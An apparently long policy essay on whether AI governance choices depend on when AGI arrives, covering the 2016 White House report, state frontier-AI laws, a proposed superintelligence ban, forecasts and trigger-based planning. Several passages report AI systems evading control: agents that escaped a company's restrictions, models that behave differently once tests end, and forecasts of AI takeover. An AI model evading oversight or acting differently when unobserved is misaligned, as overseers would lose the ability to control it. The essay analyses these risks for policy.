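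Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the council had played down the subject to avoid alarming people. The council had mentioned that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) instead compared AI with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He expected AI eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people can. He also feared that the rich would buy the most intelligent machines and use them to get richer, until ordinary people could no longer follow the most important policy debates.

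Hibbard argued that this underestimate had led to weak policy. The council recommended transparency for AI systems that states and cities bought with federal money. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and governments to search for powerful systems as they do for nuclear weapons.

This looks like a partial counterexample to "almost exactly the same policies". One of Hibbard's reasons had nothing to do with superintelligence: the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker hid software that cheated on emissions tests. Someone who thought AGI impossible could therefore support much of the transparency he proposed, but probably not the worldwide search. His forecast mostly changed how far he wanted to take a policy that the council already favoured in a mild form.

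Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, argued in his submission to the White House that people would need ways to control AGI that still worked when the system found creative ways around them. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints part of the submission. Machine learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens, which Critch thought was useful for the AI of the time but unacceptable for the final stages of building a superintelligent machine.

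If Critch is right, the second and third steps fail, because officials could learn the wrong habits from practice on weak systems. An inspector can test a hiring tool, find a fault and order the company to fix it. The same procedure would fail with a system that behaved well during tests and differently afterwards.

The AI researcher Alan Bundy approved of the council's argument for nearly the opposite reason. He saw no sign that work on AGI would get anywhere soon. His *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017) praised the council for ignoring worries about machines supplanting people, but found its treatment of present problems thin. The council said nothing about the personal data that Facebook and Google collect, didn't explain how a doctor could get reasons from a program that learns from statistics, and left out the possibility that AI would destroy jobs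 faster than society could adjust. These gaps matter more than Bundy suggested, because the council's whole plan for superintelligence was to start with the problems people already had.

MIRI called the council's report "very promising" and quoted the same paragraph with approval. A critic of AGI talk and an institute focused on the dangers of AGI both liked the policy, though they disagreed about nearly all the reasoning behind it.

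### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Several writers have tried to do deliberately what happened here by accident. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, six days before the council published, that some actions address near-term and long-term threats at once. His later paper on reconciling the two camps explained how this could work for policy. Legal scholars who write about today's robots have to learn how AI works, and agencies that regulate AI have to hire people who understand it. If AGI approaches, those people will already be in government. Baum recommended permanent posts as well as temporary fellowships, but admitted that private companies' salaries would make the posts hard to fill.

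Governments also need practice at making large companies obey the law. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that when Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook cut off Australian news outlets until the two sides reached an agreement. A state that struggles to enforce a law on news links would find it even harder to stop a company from training a model.

Baum also suggested, less convincingly, that lawmakers could write rules general enough to outlast changes in technology, such as a duty to choose whichever AI design benefits society more. No inspector could show that anyone had broken such a rule, which is the main reason it would last.

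In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that people worried about the distant future should care about current policies and collaborations, because these could significantly affect what happens later. They also argued that people worried about the present could use the first group's forecasting and contingency planning. For example, a labour ministry that studies only the software now on sale would benefit from a plan for when AI agents can do most office work.

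Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh show that the camps have reasons to talk, but talking may not lead them to agree on a law. Stix and Maas proposed a way for them to agree on one without resolving their other disagreements. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for cases in which people accept the same decision without sharing a deeper principle. For example, one campaigner may want companies to report AI incidents because software has wrongly stopped people's benefits, and another because a model might escape its developer's control.

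Stix and Maas propose this only for selected projects that benefit both camps and that each can join without giving up its view of which risks matter most. They admit that such agreements are brittle. The campaigners never settled why the reports mattered, so they would disagree about what to keep if the budget were halved. Such an agreement is also a stopgap, because it leaves the original dispute unresolved. People can also agree on a principle because it is vague. Almost everyone supports "safe AI", for example, even though some of them would forbid each other's versions of it.

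Suppose a ministry has 20 posts to fill. An official who thinks AGI is remote would choose 14 hiring inspectors and 6 testers of frontier models, while a colleague who thinks it is close would choose 5 inspectors and 15 testers. Both want at least 5 inspectors and 6 testers, so the method would let the ministry fill those 11 posts immediately, though the officials would still disagree about the other 9.

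### Eight policies compared

The council's claim covers many policies and is easier to judge one policy at a time. In the table, "either" means the policy would make sense even if AGI were impossible.

| Policy | Which view supports it? | Reason without AGI | What changes if AGI is near | Conflict with applied goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Either | Reveals fraud, break-ins and faulty decisions | Reports must cover models still inside the company | Little |
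| Independent audits | Either | Outsiders check for bias and weak security | Auditors need access to unreleased models | Competition for auditors |
| Model testing | Either | Finds models that help with hacking or pathogens | More tests for evading supervision | Competition for specialists |
| Cybersecurity | Either | Protects hospitals, banks and councils | More protection against theft of the models | Little |
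| Worker support | Either | Helps people who lose jobs to current AI | Income support matters more than retraining | Cost |
| Anti-discrimination enforcement | Either | Protects applicants, borrowers and claimants | Very little | Can slow adoption |
| Export controls | Partly either | Keep chips from hostile armed forces | Slow a rival's progress towards AGI | Lost sales, slower adoption abroad |
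| Halt to development | Mostly AGI | Weak, except for local effects of data centres | Stops a system nobody could control | Delays better tools |

Six of the eight policies make sense whether or not AGI is near, so the council was largely right about which policies to list, but less so about what they should contain. An incident system for present harms would collect reports from hospitals, employers and the public after a product is on sale. A ministry that built such a system could easily believe it had covered AGI too, but AGI would also require reports from inside the developer, because the worst event might happen before anyone outside had heard of the model.

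The right support for workers depends even more on when AGI arrives. A two-year retraining course for laid-off office staff makes sense if AI will remain unable to do the new job long after they finish. If AGI arrived during the second year, the money would have been better spent on their rent.

The prospect of AGI adds almost nothing to the case for enforcing anti-discrimination law. A government looking for policies that both camps support would therefore tend to pass over enforcement in favour of policies such as cybersecurity. But a rejected applicant's claim is no weaker because people worried about superintelligence have no particular reason to want the law enforced. It is sensible for a government short of votes to start with policies both camps support, but shared support is a poor test of which policies are best.

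Governments can also use export controls for quite different purposes. The bipartisan AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in the US Senate in April 2026, concerns "weaponizable" technology and "high-risk actors", according to the full title in LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). This military rationale doesn't depend on AGI. A month earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of large AI data centres. It would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

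The data-centre bill makes the case for a halt look less dependent on AGI than the table suggests. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) include Elon Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon" and a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Congress could lift the moratorium by passing laws on safety reviews, protection for workers and the environment, and approval by local communities. A town worried about its electricity bills could support such a moratorium without any opinion on AGI. The table's "mostly AGI" label applies to a halt on making models more capable, which is much harder to justify by electricity bills.

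### Three state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

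The case for these laws doesn't depend on AGI. Legislators could defend nearly all of California's law even if AI never improved again. It covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the dangers it lists include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as models that evade their developer's control.

Yet the laws do little for most people AI harms today. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million applicants wouldn't count, nor would a chatbot that helped with thousands of small frauds. A policy can be justified without AGI and still not help the rejected applicants, but the council's argument treats the two as the same.

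SB 53's whistleblower protections have a similar limit. They cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents and who warn of a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. An engineer who discovers that a model marks down applicants from one neighbourhood has to rely on other laws. The published frameworks are more useful because they cover cybersecurity, and people already use AI to attack hospitals and government departments.

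New York's shorter deadline could help with those attacks too. If a developer finds that criminals have stolen a model and are using it to break into networks, a warning within three days is far more useful to a hospital than one within fifteen. But the developer reports to the state, so the hospital benefits only if officials pass the warning on. The $1 million fine is also small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and hardly noticeable for the largest developers.

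Illinois may do the most about present harms in the long run, if its audits create a profession of people who know how to examine AI. But New York City's experience with hiring software shows that an audit requirement may lead to few published audits. Since 2023 the city has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit results from only 18. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers had a lot of freedom to decide whether it covered their software. Illinois should have less trouble establishing who is covered, since there are only a few frontier developers and they are well known.

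A separate Illinois law, in force since January 2026, protects job applicants by forbidding employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requiring them to disclose its use. The state therefore regulates both hiring software and frontier models. This is some evidence that a legislature can do both, though it doesn't show whether Illinois has enough staff to enforce both.

### A ban on superintelligence

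The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is a much harder case for the council's claim. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar bill in Britain.

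In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors relied heavily on events that had already happened. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one incident, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, more than 1,000 AI agents at the company got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages as they worked around its restrictions.

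Those incidents are a strong argument for containment, outside monitoring and quick reporting, whatever anyone thinks about AGI. They support a pause less clearly, and they can't justify a permanent ban by themselves. The sponsors' case for a ban also requires that developers could build superintelligence and that people couldn't correct it after a mistake. If developers can't build it, the ban forbids something that will never exist. The ban is therefore AGI-oriented policy, while the same bill's duty to monitor models for hacking is applied policy.

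The bill also covers less advanced systems than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI too. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors announced the bill on the day OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. If it does, the bill would outlaw a product that people already use.

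Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) finds the same problem elsewhere in the bill, which would ban anyone from developing, owning, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would ban the leading models. The criminal penalties also cover people who break the law recklessly but not intentionally.

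A bank that uses one of these models to catch fraud would have to give it up, even though the bank has no interest in AI research, so the AGI aim and the applied aim conflict directly. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes new restrictions on technology, objects in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that Americans would lose tangible benefits and China would gain an advantage, while the underlying risks would remain. The sponsors would address the last two points through international agreements and export controls, but the bill can't settle whether China would agree.

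Supporters could defend the breadth of the precursor clause. If a system that automates AI research might produce superintelligence within months, a law that applied only to superintelligence itself would come too late. The ban has to apply earlier, but the earlier it applies, the more useful software it prohibits. How much useful software a legislator should be willing to give up depends on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might come, a judgement the council had hoped to avoid.

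Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might vote for it. Such a bill would not have to cover the bank's fraud detection. But it would have to define self-improvement, which the September bill mentions once without defining, and distinguish a model that helps engineers write code from one that designs its successor. To enforce that distinction, officials would need to know what was happening inside the companies before release, so they would need the incident reports and independent auditors that both camps already support.

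## How should the expected date of AGI change what a government does now?

A capacity such as a testing body has a lead time, which is the time between the decision to build it and the day it works. If AGI will arrive long after a capacity started today would be working, a government can wait for better evidence and still be ready. If AGI will arrive before then, even starting today may be too late, and the money would do more good spent on something quicker to build.

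### How long things take

Some policies that national AI strategies include or depend on have lead times of about one to fifteen years.

| Capacity | Example | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| State law on frontier developers | California's SB 53, from its introduction in January 2025 to its start in January 2026 | 1 year |
| EU law on high-risk AI | The AI Act, from the first proposal in April 2021 to the postponed start of these duties in December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
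| Testing body | Britain's taskforce, from its announcement in April 2023 to about 30 technical staff in May 2024 | About 1 year |
| Nuclear power | Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, from state approval in 2009 to full operation in 2024 | 15 years |
| Skilled workers | An American electrician's apprenticeship | 4 to 5 years |

The short times make these policies look a little quicker than they were. SB 53 drew on work for a bill that California's governor had vetoed the year before, and Britain hired its testers quickly but still hasn't given them legal powers. Some power stations also take far less than fifteen years. Builders can often finish a gas-fired plant in two or three years once they have permits, turbines and a grid connection, though each of those can involve a long wait.

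Strategies cover similar lengths of time. Britain's 2021 strategy was a ten-year plan, and ChatGPT came out fourteen months into it. Canada's adoption target is for 2034.

AI has changed much faster than this. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of programming tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a human programmer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model behind the original ChatGPT managed tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR first estimated that the length doubled about every seven months. For more recent models, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year.

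Suppose a laid-off programmer starts a two-year course when AI can do one-hour tasks. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, it will reach 11 hours by graduation. If it doubles every three and a half months, it will reach about 116 hours, or nearly three working weeks. The course may have been the wrong one, and the labour ministry that paid for it would find out only at the end.

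These estimates cover programming, which AI companies have worked especially hard to automate. We can infer little from them about electrical work. The electrician's apprenticeship takes more than twice as long as the programming course but may still be the safer choice, so a ministry also needs to know which jobs AI will automate first.

### Two dilemmas about acting early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change how it develops but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

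For example, American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, when a ban would have cost little. By the 1970s oil companies and carmakers had designed refineries and engines around it, and the United States did not finish removing it from fuel for ordinary cars until 1996. Some doctors had warned in the 1920s that the lead would poison people. A government may therefore receive a correct warning early but be unable to tell it from mistaken ones.

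Some AI models are even harder to change than petrol. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A government that discovers a danger a month after release therefore cannot phase the model out, even over twenty years.

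The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes a closely related "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. It arises because AI improves faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. The report gives several reasons why that evidence is hard to get. Tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. And developers have commercial reasons not to share what they know.

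Collingridge was mostly concerned with technologies that become hard to change, but Bengio and colleagues add that policies can become entrenched too. The EU's experience shows how this could happen. The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and barely addressed general-purpose models. Lawmakers added rules for those models during the negotiations, many of them after ChatGPT's release. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, companies would have spent money complying with a law that barely covered the models about to become widely used.

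Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they can easily correct. A duty to report incidents is easy to reverse, because a legislature can repeal it and the companies will have lost only some staff time. A half-built power station is much harder to undo. Reporting also reduces the ignorance that causes the dilemma. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, recommends that governments set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence. But reports take time to accumulate too, so a government that wants two years of them before deciding on a stricter law has to start collecting them two years before that decision.

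### When does it pay to start now?

The following example uses invented numbers. A ministry writing a five-year strategy is considering a team to test the first AGI systems and advise on containing them. The team would cost 3 units and take two years to build. If AGI arrived and the country had no team, it would suffer a large loss, which a working team would reduce by 40 units. The ministry expects clear warning signs only six months before AGI, so a team begun at the first warning would be ready eighteen months too late.

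If AGI arrives in the first two years, the team can't help, whatever the ministry decides today. If AGI arrives in years three to five, a team begun now will be ready and a team begun at the warning won't be. The ministry can leave later arrivals to its next strategy. The number it needs is therefore the chance that AGI arrives in years three to five. Call this chance *p*. Starting now saves 40 × *p* on average and costs 3, so it pays if

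40 × *p* > 3, or *p* > 3/40 = 7.5%.

An official who thinks AGI will probably take decades could still put its chance of arriving in those three years at 10%, and should then support the team. The same official should reject a commitment that costs 30 and brings the same benefit, such as a large computing centre built only for AGI, because it would be worthwhile only if the chance were at least 30/40, or 75%. Someone can therefore consistently think AGI is unlikely soon and want a little preparation for it, or expect AGI within five years and oppose an expensive plan.

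The result depends on more than the date, as the next table shows.

| Change to the example | Cost of starting now | Gain if AGI arrives in years three to five | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 40 | 7.5% |
| The commitment is much larger | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| Warnings come early half the time | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| The team also prevents present harms worth 2 | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| The team displaces applied work worth 5 | 5 | 40 | 12.5% |
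| The team has a one-in-ten chance of working | 3 | 4 | 75% |

If clear warnings come more than two years ahead, the ministry can wait for them and lose nothing. If this happens half the time, starting now helps in only half the cases and the chance needed doubles to 15%. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because a ministry that waits will sometimes have to pay the 3 anyway.)

A lower chance of AGI is enough to justify spending that is also useful without it. A team that tests models for AGI can also test whether they help people break into hospitals' computer systems. If that work is worth 2 of the team's cost of 3, only the remaining 1 depends on AGI, and a 2.5% chance is enough. If it is worth 3 or more, the ministry should fund the team even if AGI is impossible.

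But the ministry might staff the team with people who would otherwise inspect hiring software. If their inspections would have saved job applicants 5, the true cost of the team is 5. This raises the chance needed to justify the team to 12.5%, which would change the mind of the official who put it at 10%. The figure for the inspectors is also probably more reliable than the one for AGI, since the ministry can look up how many cases they closed last year.

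The last row concerns whether the team would make any difference. An official might doubt that a company in another country would listen to its findings. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that it would, the expected gain falls from 40 to 4, and even this cheap team is worth funding only if the chance of AGI in years three to five is at least 75%. Two officials who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive may instead disagree about whether anyone would act on the team's findings.

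The ministry could also wait and decide next year. Suppose it spreads the cost of 3 evenly over five years and thinks AGI has a 4% chance of arriving in each of years three, four and five. Postponing the team by a year saves 0.6, but the team then won't be ready in year three, an expected loss of 4% of 40, or 1.6. Waiting is still the worse choice, but it would be better if the chance of arrival in year three were below 1.5%. A ministry that expects to know much more in a year has an additional reason to wait.

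The weakest number in the example is 40. Somebody who thinks unprepared countries could face extinction might replace it with 4,000, and then a chance of less than 0.1% would justify the team. But using 4,000 would also justify almost any other plan with some chance of helping, so the calculation would no longer help the ministry choose. The ministry would have to compare the plans by how much harm each prevents for the money.

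### What the forecasts measure

The ministry still has to put a number on *p*, and the best-known forecasts and findings don't supply one directly.

In 2016, the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council said AGI was "at least decades" away, citing what it called the consensus of private-sector experts. The council had good reason to distrust early dates. In 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. The council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put AGI about 20 years ahead. Forecasters in 1950 and in 2012 can't both have been right about that. But their record shows only that they were bad at forecasting, which is not evidence that AGI is far away.

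In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) concludes that policymakers should stop treating AGI as imminent, and that the public suffers when they believe the industry's promises. He cites a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In it, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred prioritizing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

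The first result is weaker evidence about timing than Salvaggio suggests. A researcher who expects somebody to find a new method in 2028 would have given the same answer as one who expects AGI in 2100. "Current approaches" has also become harder to define. Bengio and colleagues note that AI has increasingly improved through techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it work through intermediate steps before it answers. Respondents who answered "unlikely" may or may not have counted those techniques as scaling. The 77% expressed a preference about goals, which a person can hold whatever date they expect for AGI.

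Later research on the speed of progress is more worrying. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several steady and accelerating growth curves to past results on four measures of AI's abilities, then checked which best predicted results the researchers had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. The researchers attribute this acceleration to models that reason step by step.

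The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion. Scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

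METR's staff guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But they found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

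This measures the speed of progress, but a ministry that wants a date also has to know how much progress is still needed. If AGI was twenty years away at the old pace, doubling the pace brings it to ten, and if it was two years away, to one. Nobody has measured how much is needed, partly because people disagree about what would count as AGI. The finding is also limited to "well-specified tasks", and much of what people do at work has no clear right answer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding without that limit, as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and an official who read only that summary would think METR had measured more than it did.

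In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible, and hoped governments would reduce it by slowing the companies down.

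A few days later he gave shorter-term estimates in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These are one expert's estimates, and he was speaking as a private citizen. They also depend on what companies and governments do, so if governments act on the warning and nothing happens, that won't show he was wrong.

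Christiano's estimate and METR's finding shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that METR's work helped change Christiano's view, along with hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. METR also began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded and now runs.

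Bengio and colleagues considered three outcomes plausible by 2030 rather than predicting a single date for AGI. Progress could slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI began to accelerate AI research. METR's finding makes a dramatic speed-up more likely than it seemed in February, though test scores could keep rising while AI remained poor at long, messy work.

A very early date strengthens the case for measures with short lead times, but not for every kind of preparation. If Christiano is right and superintelligence arrives next year, the team in the example will be half-built and useless. He asks for a quicker measure. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because a company that later slowed down for safety could be overtaken by whoever had stolen its methods. He thinks fixing the security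 would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He concedes that few people share his view on this pause.

A ministry can decide on some policies without settling which forecaster is right. Suppose its advisers' estimates of the chance of AGI in years three to five range from 5% to 40%. All of them should support the team that also prevents present harms, which is justified if the chance is at least 2.5%, and reject the commitment that requires a chance of at least 75%. Their disagreement matters only for policies with thresholds in between, such as the basic team at 7.5% or the one that displaces inspectors at 12.5%. The ministry could decide on the other policies first and debate the chance of AGI only for these.

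### Triggers instead of dates

Governments can also deal with the uncertainty by planning for a capability rather than a date. In a trigger-based plan, officials decide in advance what they will measure, what result will trigger a response, and what the response will be. AI companies call these "if-then" commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks that describe how they will manage risks as their models become more capable.

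The nearest government example is Trump's order of June 2026, under which developers can give the government early access to models whose hacking ability passes a threshold. The order has a measurement, a threshold and a prepared response, but the response is voluntary and the threshold covers only hacking. In 2016 the Obama administration asked officials to watch for milestones towards general intelligence, but it didn't attach a response to any of them, so no department had to act when AI learned to translate and write poetry.

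An older American programme comes closer to a full trigger. Under federal law, unemployed people can receive up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state passes a set level and has risen enough from the previous two years. Nobody has to forecast a recession or agree on its cause. A government could treat jobs lost to AI the same way, by paying more to people in an occupation when employment in it fell by a set amount. This would help office workers replaced by software whether or not anyone called the software AGI.

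Officials still need time to respond after AI reaches a trigger. If they need a year, they have to set the trigger at a level AI will reach at least a year before the danger. Suppose a government decides that AI able to do month-long programming tasks, of about 160 hours, would be unsafe without new controls, and that the controls take twelve months to put in place. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, the trigger should be at about 49 hours. If it doubles every three and a half months, the trigger should be at about 15 hours, which is not far above what METR measured in February. Officials can gain some time through inexpensive preparation, such as drafting the law, listing experts they could borrow from universities, and agreeing with developers on how inspectors would get access.

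The main weakness of a trigger is that people may miss it or change what it means, especially if those who run the test stand to lose from the response. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August 2026 the company wrote in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

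METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so if Anthropic missed the crossing, that may have done no harm. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, the company had to decide when its expectations were strong enough to count.

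A government can also tie a trigger to the wrong event. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and objected that its argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it by itself. A government that watched only for full automation would have the same problem. It could conclude that nothing had changed because engineers were still working, even though each was getting several times as much done.

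Governments also have trouble judging progress because most of the evidence is inside the companies. The National Science and Technology Council warned in 2016 that competition could make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. Ten years later METR got unusually good access to Anthropic, but the company could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry even for somebody who wants AI to slow down, but without the evidence a ministry can't check the result. A government that wants to rely on such a measurement needs a legal right to see the evidence in confidence, and passing that law will also take time.

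If the government did the measuring, that would help with secrecy, but the definition could still be wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in many American states stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising compared with the previous two years. Extra unemployment benefits were about to stop while people still needed them, so in December 2010 Congress let states compare with the previous three years instead. Changing that trigger was sensible, but it is much harder to judge such a change when a company proposes it shortly before releasing a product.

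A government could use fixed dates as a backup by ordering a test every six months and automatically requiring stricter reporting if a developer refused access or the testers could not reach a conclusion. A developer would then be unable to avoid stricter reporting by refusing a test or making its result hard to interpret.

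## What became of earlier government programmes with ambitious AI goals?

In the 1980s, Japan, the United States and Britain each funded a programme, lasting five years or more, to build much more intelligent computers. None reached its main goal in the time allowed, though each produced something useful. Britain's programme was partly an attempt to catch up, because the country had cut its funding for general-purpose AI a decade earlier after a sceptical report.

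| Programme | Dates | Budget | Goal | Technical bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation Computer Systems (Japan) | 1982–1992 | More than $400 million | Computers that reason, converse and translate | Logic programming on parallel machines |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machines that see, hear, speak and think like a person | New chips, parallel computers and AI software, developed together |
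| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988, with some projects until 1990 | £350 million | A computer industry that could compete abroad | Spread over four fields, one of them AI |

### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The planners wanted computers that people could talk to and that could answer questions from a large store of knowledge. One target was a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary that would do 90% of the work correctly. A new institute, ICOT, opened the next year with about 40 researchers, most on loan from computer companies.

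The planners thought of intelligence largely as logical reasoning, so they designed the computers for logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, from the rule that every firm with more than 50 staff must file a report and the fact that a particular firm has 60, the computer derives that this firm must file. ICOT's researchers expected to speed this up by having many processors work on different rules at once. They designed a programming language for this and special machines to run it.

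ICOT built the machines, the largest of which had 512 processors, and used them to prove mathematical theorems and compare proteins. But ordinary chips improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy special ones, and few programmers outside the project used ICOT's language. The method also depended on people writing rules, and nobody could write enough of them to translate everyday text well. Today's translation systems learned from huge collections of text instead.

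In June 1992 the Japanese government offered to give the software from its Fifth Generation computer project to anyone who wanted it. The New York Times called the project "Japan's Lost Generation". Yet according to its report, which Thayer Watkins excerpts, Japanese executives thought such projects could be worthwhile even without useful products. This one had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

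### How Japan's announcement spread

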